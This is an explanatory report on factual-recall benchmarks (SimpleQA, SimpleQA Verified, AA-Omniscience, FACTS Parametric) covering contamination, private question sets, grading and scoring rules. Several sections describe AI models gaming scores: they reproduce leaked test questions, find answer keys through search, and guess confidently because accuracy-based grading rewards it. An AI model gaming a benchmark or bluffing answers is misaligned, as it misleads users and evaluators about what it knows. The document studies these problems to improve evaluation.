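One way to look for contamination is to check whether a model can reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which are trained to continue text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after it answered. The researchers then checked whether the extra text contained other questions from the same test. A match had to include the whole question, any answer options, and the reference answer.

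Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo in one HumanEval problem. This could not have happened by chance, so the test files, or copies of them, must have been in the training data.

The results for factual recall were much less alarming. None of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA. That figure is a minimum, because the matching rule ignores paraphrases and a model could have learned the answers without being able to reproduce the questions word for word. SimpleQA was not among the 20 benchmarks in the study.

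There is little evidence about contamination on SimpleQA itself. Epoch AI suspects contamination on SimpleQA Verified in one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. That is a reason to distrust that model's score, but it is far from showing that developers have generally trained on the test. The other 2025 and 2026 scores on the public versions could still reflect a little unnoticed contamination.

Publishing the answers also means that a model with web search can find them during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity and logged every page they retrieved. Each agent's search results included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, for between 43 and 52 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Two of the agents answered all of these questions correctly, about seven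 percentage points better than on the rest.

The seven-point gain was not statistically significant, and because it applied to only about 1% of the questions, it added less than a tenth of a point to the total score. But the count covers only one website. When Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before SimpleQA's release, scores fell, which may mean that later pages had been giving answers away. The date filter is imperfect, though, and may also have hidden useful older pages. None of this directly affects closed-book scores, but a training crawler can also find any copy that a search agent can.

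### Keeping questions private

The obvious way to keep a test usable is to withhold its questions. Jackson and colleagues released only 600 questions, 10% of the original AA-Omniscience. They chose them to match the full set's mix of subjects and to give models about the same scores. Developers can use the public questions to estimate a model's overall result, but there are too few to judge it on a single field such as law.

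Google's FACTS Parametric has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets in their main results, which limits the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent it. For example, a model that would normally answer half of each set correctly, but has memorised every public answer, would score 100% on the public set and 50% on the private set, or 75% combined. Reporting the two scores separately would expose the problem.

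This comparison is probably the best check for contamination on a recall test, because the private questions supply the other facts of similar obscurity that a public test lacks. Artificial Analysis publishes one for AA-Omniscience v1.1, which it released in October 2026. Across 86 models, the public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

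The agreement is weak evidence against contamination because it was almost certain at launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) had only just released the new public subset, and had calibrated it so that results on the two sets would agree. The figures are more useful as a baseline. If a model released in 2027 scores ten points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions, deliberately or not.

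Outsiders can't check a private answer key for errors. They found many of SimpleQA's faults only because it was public. Users of AA-Omniscience must rely on Artificial Analysis to find and fix its errors. A private set also isn't perfectly secure, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could keep the questions and look up the answers itself.

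For tests that are already public, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes adjusting the scores. If a model can recite a question, the paper's "Anti-Hack" score counts that question as wrong, and the total number of questions stays the same. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which takes it from first among the four models to last. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because the model would surely have answered some of those questions correctly without seeing them beforehand. On OpenBookQA, the model's adjusted score is 14%, lower than it would get by guessing among the four options. The adjusted score is therefore better read as a lower limit on what the model can do, and even that limit accounts only for leaks that the recitation test can detect.

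### Removing solved questions

Even a test that never leaks eventually becomes saturated. The best net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) rose from 48 when the test came out in late October 2026 to 67 by early December.

That version had already dropped the questions that models found too easy. Artificial Analysis reports that the revision lowered net scores by an average of 2 points, with a median fall of 0.6, so most models changed very little and a few fell much further. As with SimpleQA Verified, the changes probably pushed scores in opposite directions, since the company removed easy questions but also repaired faulty ones.

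A single mild revision like this does little harm to comparisons over time, but repeated revisions can do a great deal. In an invented example, models A, B and C come out in successive years, and each knows everything the previous one knew. On the original 1,000 questions, they get 400, 700 and 850 right. When B appears, the testers remove 300 questions that both A and B solved. When C appears, they remove 350 more that both B and C solved, including all the remaining ones that A could answer.

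| Model | Original test (1,000 questions) | First revision (700) | Second revision (350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 57% | 14% |
| C | 85% | 79% | 57% |

B scores 57% on the test as revised in the year of B's release, and C scores 57% on the next year's revision. Someone who follows only the current leader's score on the current version would see no progress, even though C can answer half of the questions that B could not. A's score on the second revision makes it look as if A cannot answer any factual questions.

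B and C are 15 points apart on the original test and 43 points apart on the second revision, so the revised test separates the newest models far more clearly. This helps people choose between current models but makes it harder to measure how much models have improved.

Removing solved questions also raises the share of faulty ones, as an adversarial filter does. If 30 of the original 1,000 reference answers are wrong, nearly all 30 will stay in the test. They make up 3% of the original, 4.3% of the first revision and 8.6% of the second, so the highest score that a fully knowledgeable model can expect drops from 97% to about 91%. The answer key therefore needs to be checked again each time easy questions are removed. Haas and colleagues rightly cleaned their set before making the final cut for difficulty. Otherwise, some of the final 1,000 questions would have been hard only because their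 reference answers were wrong.

The simplest way to preserve comparisons is to run older models on the new version. Artificial Analysis shows models' scores on both versions of AA-Omniscience side by side. But companies regularly withdraw older models, which then can't be retested. Testers can instead use models tested on both versions to estimate how much harder the new one is, and convert scores from one to the other. This estimate is less reliable when those models are all much stronger than the old ones, because removing a question affects only models that could answer it. In the invented example, the first revision lowers C's score by 6 points and A's by 26, so no single correction would suit both.

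## Running the test and grading the answers

Two laboratories can test the same model with the same questions and answer key and still report different scores. Testers decide whether the model may search the web, how much it may reason, and what to tell it about declining to answer. They nearly always use another language model to grade the thousands of free-text responses.

### Search and reasoning

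Search makes the biggest difference, since models with tools get almost every SimpleQA Verified question right. Many recent models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This matters less than search, but more than one might expect for questions that leave little to work out, such as what year a Colombian town was founded.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, all three recalled more answers on SimpleQA Verified, even though 90% of its questions involve only a single step. There was no sign that the more complex questions benefited more.

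Part of the gain from reasoning didn't depend on its content. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of the questions correctly. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose to 26.2%. Haas and colleagues, who used the model's standard settings and a different grader, measured 27.8%. A results table that lists only "Gemini 2.5 Flash" could therefore show about 21% or about 28%.

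Once reasoning is on, adding more seems to make little difference. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public library of test code and results, lists o3 at 49.4% on SimpleQA with low or default reasoning effort and 48.6% with high effort. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 was 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest-scoring effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis. Gaps this small could be partly chance, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Jackson and colleagues ran the original AA-Omniscience ten times on several models and found that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005, which is half a percentage point if a perfect score is 1, as it presumably is.

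### What testers tell the model about not knowing

SimpleQA grades abstentions separately, but the prompt doesn't mention this. OpenAI gives its GPT models a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant and gives its o-series reasoning models no such instruction. Whether a model declines a question therefore depends on its training, and models differ greatly in how often they decline, as the launch results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

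For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues tell the model the question's topic and ask for only the answer. They also tell it to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't tell it how many points it loses for a wrong answer.

SimpleQA's approach is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one. But a model that guesses on SimpleQA isn't disobeying an instruction, so its wrong answers are weak evidence that it can't recognise the gaps in its knowledge. AA-Omniscience is fairer in this respect because it gives every model the same instruction, but its results also depend on how each model reacts to the wording.

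Such reactions can be extreme. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on questions from TriviaQA and a similar set. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

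Naming the option to abstain thus changed the models' behaviour far more than the stated stakes did. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the jump to 91% is a poor guide to how the largest models behave. But it shows that one line in a prompt can determine how often a model answers.

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 450 right. Testers then run it again with a prompt that invites abstention, and it declines 300 questions, including 60 it had answered correctly the first time. Its accuracy falls from 45% to 39%, while its accuracy given attempted rises from 45% to about 56%, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. If another model were tested only with the second prompt and also got 39% right, it would look less knowledgeable than the first model did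 on its first run, though the two might have equal knowledge.

Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare because both the questions and the prompts differ. If a model scores 50% on SimpleQA and 40% on AA-Omniscience, the second test's questions may be harder for it, the prompt may lead it to decline more of them, or both may be true.

### Sorting answers into three grades

The simplest way to grade a short answer is to match its text to the reference answer, but models word their answers in too many ways for this to work well. Moon tested two graders against carefully checked labels for 240 replies. A program that matched text against lists of accepted answers agreed with the labels on 83.8% of the replies, and a language model with SimpleQA-style instructions agreed on 97.1%.

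Such an autograder doesn't have to answer the question itself, because it receives the reference answer along with the question, the response, rules and worked examples. It returns a letter for one of the three grades. Wei and colleagues base the grades on whether the response contains the whole reference answer and whether anything in it contradicts that answer. In the World Cup example, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect even though it includes the right name, because otherwise a model could score well by listing many players. A wrong answer is still incorrect when it is hedged, as in "I think it was Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not sure."

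A right answer is graded correct even if the model hedges. For example, an answer that correctly names both of Barack Obama's children still counts if the model adds that it would have to double-check. Because the grades don't reflect how sure a model sounds, researchers measure stated confidence with a separate prompt.

A response is graded "not attempted" whenever it lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it, so the grade covers some partial answers as well as refusals. For example, if the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives Malia's name and expresses uncertainty about her sister's is "not attempted". A response of only "Malia" is graded incorrect, presumably because it presents half the answer as the whole.

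A numerical response must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct because both round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect. If it is 8,282, only 8,282 is correct. The margin therefore depends on how the question writer rounded the figure rather than on how precisely anyone could be expected to know it. One worked example in the grader's instructions contradicts the rule by accepting a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73.

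### AA-Omniscience's fourth grade

Jackson and colleagues added a grade called "partially correct" for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. On their question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partially correct answer doesn't count towards accuracy, but it isn't treated as false.

This is sensible, because a user who reads "25" has learned something true. SimpleQA's rule for numbers would put "25" in the same category as "28.0".

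The extra grade also gives the grader another boundary to judge, and the instructions are inconsistent about whether an unnecessarily precise answer is correct or only partially correct. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28, because it gives more detail than the question requires.

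Google's FACTS Parametric has a different fourth grade, "unknown", which the grader can assign when it can't determine whether the response matches the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues report that this option made the grader's other grades more accurate.

### How often graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's autograder by reading 100 responses it had graded correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted. They disagreed with two of the 300 grades. They call the check informal, and with a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

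Small grading error rates, like errors in the answer key, matter more as models improve. In SimpleQA's audit, the autograder wrongly rejected 15 answers, which were only 1.5% of the total but more than a quarter of those marked incorrect.

Other checks have found similarly high agreement on ordinary short answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on 4,160 responses and found that they agreed on 98.2%. In most of the disagreements, Gemini chose one of two in-between categories, "partially" or "other", while GPT-5 gave a definite grade. Agreement between two graders doesn't prove that they are right, because both may misread a response in the same way.

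Graders seem to do worst at deciding whether a model has declined to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a person and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini each judged 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and they disagreed on 16. In 10 of these, GPT-4o-mini labeled the response an abstention and the person did not. Unanswerable questions probably invite vaguer responses than SimpleQA's do, so 16% is likely too high for SimpleQA. Still, figures for how often models abstain are less reliable than figures for how often they are right.

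Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate graders against human grades and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched them most closely. It did better than GPT-5, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the best grader. They don't report how high the agreement was, so it's hard to say how many of the benchmark's grades are wrong.

Haas and colleagues went looking for difficult cases instead of estimating an average. They collected responses to SimpleQA Verified from several models and had the original autograder grade each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes a model's output much more random. Clear-cut responses should get the same grade almost every time, even then. The team read the responses whose ten grades varied most and found four recurring problems:

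- The response was right but added information or corrected an assumption in the question.
- It gave a number close to the reference answer, such as 180 stars an hour instead of 200.
- It asserted that the information didn't exist or was hard to find.
- It avoided the question, for example by stating that the television series *Severance* never specifies how many years a character worked in his department. (The reference answer is 7.)

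Grading the same response several times and checking for disagreement is an efficient way to find responses for which the grading instructions are ambiguous. It can't find mistakes that the grader makes consistently, because a response that gets the same wrong grade every time shows no disagreement.

### Repairs in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues fixed the grading of numeric answers by dropping the rule about significant figures and writing an acceptable range into each reference answer. They sorted 201 numeric answers by type. They still required an exact match for 89, mostly small counts. They allowed about 1% either way for 84 medium-sized quantities and about 5% for 12 very large ones, and excluded 16 because they were codes, identifiers or errors. On the question about UN Volunteers, where the reference answer is 8,282, a response of 8,333 used to be counted as incorrect and is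 now counted as correct.

This step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%. Because the model answers nearly every question, the gain corresponds to about 20 more correct answers, or roughly one in five of the 96 questions that received a range. The effect is surprisingly large, given that GPT-5 and o3 finished only 0.4 points apart on the final version of the test.

The ranges make grading more consistent, but they can reward approximate answers. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. One model's answer was off by 46, and it would be harsh to call that a hallucination. But the new range accepts any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer of "about 2.1 million" gets full credit.

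Under the revised instructions, the grader should judge only the part of a response that answers the question and ignore any extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. A model that correctly names the governor of Assam in early 1949 can therefore add a doubtful date for the end of his term and still be marked correct. This suits a test of whether the model knows one particular fact, but the grade does not reflect false statements elsewhere in the response.

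SimpleQA Verified also changed the grading instructions for lists of guesses. In SimpleQA's original examples, a response that lists several possible answers is incorrect. In SimpleQA Verified, it counts as not attempted unless the model eventually settles on one answer, which is then graded. "It was either van Dijk or Weghorst" therefore changes from incorrect to not attempted. "Van Dijk and Weghorst" should remain incorrect because it says both men scored.

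Haas and colleagues wanted to stop models from benefiting by listing guesses, and their rule gives no credit for such a list. But the rule is more lenient than the original examples, because a list that would have counted as a false answer now counts as an abstention.

They also added examples of evasive responses, such as one that reports finding no information about Obama's children, and classed them as not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, instead counts a response as incorrect if the model invents a reason for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. The Korean rule seems better for measuring hallucination, because a user who reads that no records exist has been misinformed. It also makes grading harder, because the grader must decide whether the excuse is false.

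### When the grader changes

Different benchmarks use different graders, and AA-Omniscience has changed its own twice.

| Test | Grades | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Three | A ChatGPT model |
| SimpleQA Verified | Three, with revised rules | GPT-4.1 |
| FACTS Parametric | Three, plus "unknown" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average of three gradings |
| AA-Omniscience at launch | Three, plus "partially correct" | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
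| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Three, plus "partially correct" | GPT-5.6 Luna |

FACTS Parametric uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade both Google's own models and their competitors. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the models' ranking stayed the same. This makes serious favouritism unlikely, although Gemini was one of the panel's three members.

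Artificial Analysis replaced its grader with Gemini 3 Flash in early 2026, because the original was no longer supported, and then with GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The 39% accuracy in November 2025 and the 79% in December 2026 therefore come from different graders as well as different questions. Judging by how often graders agree elsewhere, the change of grader might account for a point or two of the 40-point rise.

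Results on the same benchmark may come from different graders. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a ready-made version of both tests, lets users choose the grader model and the tested model's settings. It also offers two ways of reading the grader's verdict, and the default differs from the one in OpenAI's original code. Reproducing a score from it requires knowing all of these choices.

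## Turning grades into a score

Grading produces counts of correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and questions not attempted (n). To rank models, testers have to turn these counts into one number, which means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Any of three models could have come first on SimpleQA at its launch, depending on that decision.

### Accuracy and the F-score

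Accuracy is c ÷ (c + i + n), the share of all questions that the model gets right. Wrong answers and abstentions count the same, so a guess can raise accuracy but never lower it. Accuracy given attempted is c ÷ (c + i), which leaves out abstentions. It can reward abstaining, since a model that answered one question correctly and abstained on the rest would score 100%.

Wei and colleagues combine the two in the F-score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The result lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers. Written in terms of the counts, it is

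F = 2 ÷ [(c + i + n)/c + (c + i)/c] = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n).

If a model answers every question, n is zero and the F-score equals its accuracy. A model that abstains on some questions can reach the same F-score with fewer correct answers. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts can match that score by correctly answering only about 19% of all the questions.

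In the denominator of the F-score, each wrong answer adds 2 and each abstention adds 1. The F-score therefore penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention, but the difference is too small to discourage much guessing.

### When a guess raises the F-score

Suppose a model has left a question blank, and its best guess has a probability *q* of being right. Call the bottom half of the formula D, so that its F-score is 2c ÷ D. If the model answers after all, D rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, because the question stops adding 1 as an abstention and starts adding 2 as an attempt. The top half rises by 2 if the guess is right, or by 2*q* on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score if

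(2c + 2*q*) ÷ (D + 1) > 2c ÷ D.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *q* > c ÷ D, and c ÷ D is half the F-score. A guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues prove that guessing always raises a model's expected F-score when the model is more than 50% sure. This is correct but understates the problem, because a guess helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score, and that threshold is never above 50%. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% at launch, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

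Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0%, so guessing would raise its score if more than 17.5% of the guesses were right. It declined 35% of the questions. If it had guessed at all of them and been right one time in five, its accuracy would have risen from 28.9% to 35.9%, and its wrong answers from 36.1% to 64.1% of all questions. Its F-score would have gone up by 0.9 points, although most users would surely consider that model worse.

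The threshold is lowest for the weakest models. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model with an F-score of 8.2%, would have gained from any guess with more than a 4.1% chance of being right. GPT-4o-mini had a slightly higher F-score, 8.6%, even though it answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 19.6% for Haiku.

### Charging for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues also describe a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *p* points, where the tester chooses *p*. An answer with a probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

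*q* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. The threshold doesn't depend on how strong the model is or how it did on the other questions.

The same formula shows how little the F-score penalizes wrong answers. GPT-4o's 19% threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.24, so one correct answer would offset roughly four wrong ones. The implied penalty rises with the F-score, reaching about 0.67 when the score is 80%, but it never exceeds 1.

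SimpleQA's launch results show how the penalty affects scores, though the ranking is now only of historical interest. The last two columns below give points per 100 questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model (2024) | Accuracy | Accuracy given attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 47.0% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 38.6% | 38.4% | −22.6 | −509 |
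| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 44.5% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 38.8% | 29.3% | −13.4 | −309 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 11.3% | 9.4% | −55.3 | −563 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 22.9% | 9.2% | −13.6 | −168 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.6% | −81.9 | −806 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 20.6% | 8.2% | −14.5 | −171 |

(Wei and colleagues print 38.0% for GPT-4o's accuracy given attempted. That must be a slip, since the figure can't be lower than the model's accuracy, and the counts give 38.6%.)

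GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores well below it when each wrong answer loses 1 point. Their order reverses at a penalty of about 0.38 points. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku score highest because they declined three-quarters of the questions, even though they gave the fewest correct answers on SimpleQA and Haiku had the lowest F-score of the eight models.

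First place is just as sensitive to the penalty for a wrong answer. o1-preview leads at penalties up to 1.15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1.15 to 1.38, and Claude 3 Sonnet above 1.38. It would be hard to argue that a penalty of 1.1 is fair and one of 1.4 is not.

Every score in the last two columns is negative, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten all eight models. To avoid a negative score with a penalty of 9, a model must be right on at least 90% of the questions it attempts, and the best of the eight managed 47%. But the prompt never mentioned a penalty. The scores show how the models' usual answers would fare under each rule, and a model told the rule might have declined far more often.

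### A penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues took up this suggestion for AA-Omniscience and set the penalty at 1. Their Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Partially correct answers count as 0, like abstentions.

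Ranking by the index instead of accuracy changed the order at the top of the launch results. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of the questions and Grok 4 on about 39%, which puts their indexes near −10 and 0. Claude 4.1 Opus was three points lower on accuracy but was wrong on only about 31% of the questions, and it had the highest index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

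Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They reply that no real model does this, since the most cautious one they tested still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. That is fair for the models of 2025, but their developers had not yet had a chance to tune a model to the index. The better reply is that refusing everything would rank lower once models know more, and the top Net Score has since reached 67 on version 1.1.

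That score belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. Since its accuracy was 79%, it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. With a penalty of 9 it would have scored about −29, so even the leading model would have done worse than silence under that rule. (AA-Omniscience selects for hard questions, and the result would be much better on the questions people usually ask.)

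Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score for each model. Version 5, from autumn 2026, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", but doesn't use the Net Score. Among the questions a model failed to get right, the non-hallucination rate is the share on which it avoided giving a wrong answer.

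The accuracy and non-hallucination figures are informative side by side, but adding them can give a better model a lower total. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of the questions and wrong on 12%, and the other 9% were partial answers or abstentions. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for non-hallucination (9 ÷ 21 of the 5 available), or 10.0 in total. An otherwise identical model that answered that last 9% correctly would earn 8.8 points for accuracy and none for non-hallucination, because every question it didn't get right would be a wrong answer. Its total would be only 8.8, although it answered more questions correctly and made no additional mistakes. The Net Score would rise from 67 to 76, which makes it the better guide for models this strong.

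### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Wei and colleagues thank Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, for pointing out the F-score's weakness. Kalai later made a much broader argument about grading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models go on producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward them for it. (The paper also has a statistical account of how such errors arise in the first place.)

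If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. So a model that always guesses will, on average, score higher than a model with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

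Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues argue that if most of those scores reward guessing, development will favour models that guess. They compare this to students bluffing in exams, except that students also live outside school, where bluffing has bad consequences.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is in ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards or are influential in their own right. Nine marked each response right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could easily score below a fair answer that contains false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because the main tests will outweigh them. They want to change how the main tests are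 scored instead.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the SimpleQA results of a small version of GPT-5 and an older model, o4-mini. The GPT-5 model answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Accuracy favours o4-mini by two points, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The F-score correctly ranks the GPT-5 model higher, at 29.7% to 24.1%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the gap is much wider, at −4 to −51.

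This comparison uses two different models, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from differences in their knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by running both models again, with and without a line in the prompt saying that abstentions would earn no points.

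| Model and prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 23.4% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini, scoring stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20.3% |

Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its apparent lack of knowledge in the first run was caution. It attempted another 62% of the questions and gained less than 6 points of accuracy, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. Its F-score fell because that rate was below 11.7%, half of its first F-score.

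### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is the earlier formula rearranged. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.) With a threshold of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the instruction would be to make a best guess.

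Tests for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The instructions for these tests explain the marking, so candidates can decide when to guess.

Stating the threshold also lets testers run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model attempts fewer of them as the threshold rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to meet the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". It requires the model only to answer or decline, whereas measuring stated confidence requires it to give a percentage.

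The *Nature* article tests how the proposal would affect a developer considering a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives points per 100 questions without and then with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
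|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column supports the complaint about accuracy. The check reduced wrong answers from all four models but also lowered their accuracy. A developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use the check.

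The table supports penalising wrong answers more strongly than it supports stating the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, the check improved the score whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty, and it helped more when the prompt didn't. The gains in the third column come from a different procedure. Abstaining can't raise the score when there is no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Those gains are real, but they don't show that the original check is compatible with high accuracy.

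Even without the check, stating the rule clearly improved scores. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 5 points to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22, because they held back more of their bad guesses. When the prompt asked for a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so the ordinary test had understated what it could recall by nine percentage points.

### Objections

It is unclear how much grading affects how models turn out. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. Developers plausibly respond to that incentive, but the evidence the paper gives for this is mostly that accuracy dominates leaderboards and companies' own reports. Its main example also suggests that a developer can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released the cautious GPT-5 model despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. The incentive may still do harm, and changing the scoring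 would be worthwhile even if grading explained only a small part of the problem.

Better models, or models with search, may still give wrong answers, because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that anyone can find. OpenAI grants that some of these models already get almost everything right on SimpleQA, but whenever a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

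A more serious problem, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* concedes, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain perfectly under exam instructions and still guess freely in conversation. Tests with a stated penalty show whether a model can abstain, but tests without one are still needed to see whether it does so when no penalty is mentioned. The proposal is therefore better as a supplement to the ordinary SimpleQA prompt than as a replacement for it.

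It is also unclear how well models follow such instructions. The small models in Moon's experiment barely reacted to the stated threshold. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

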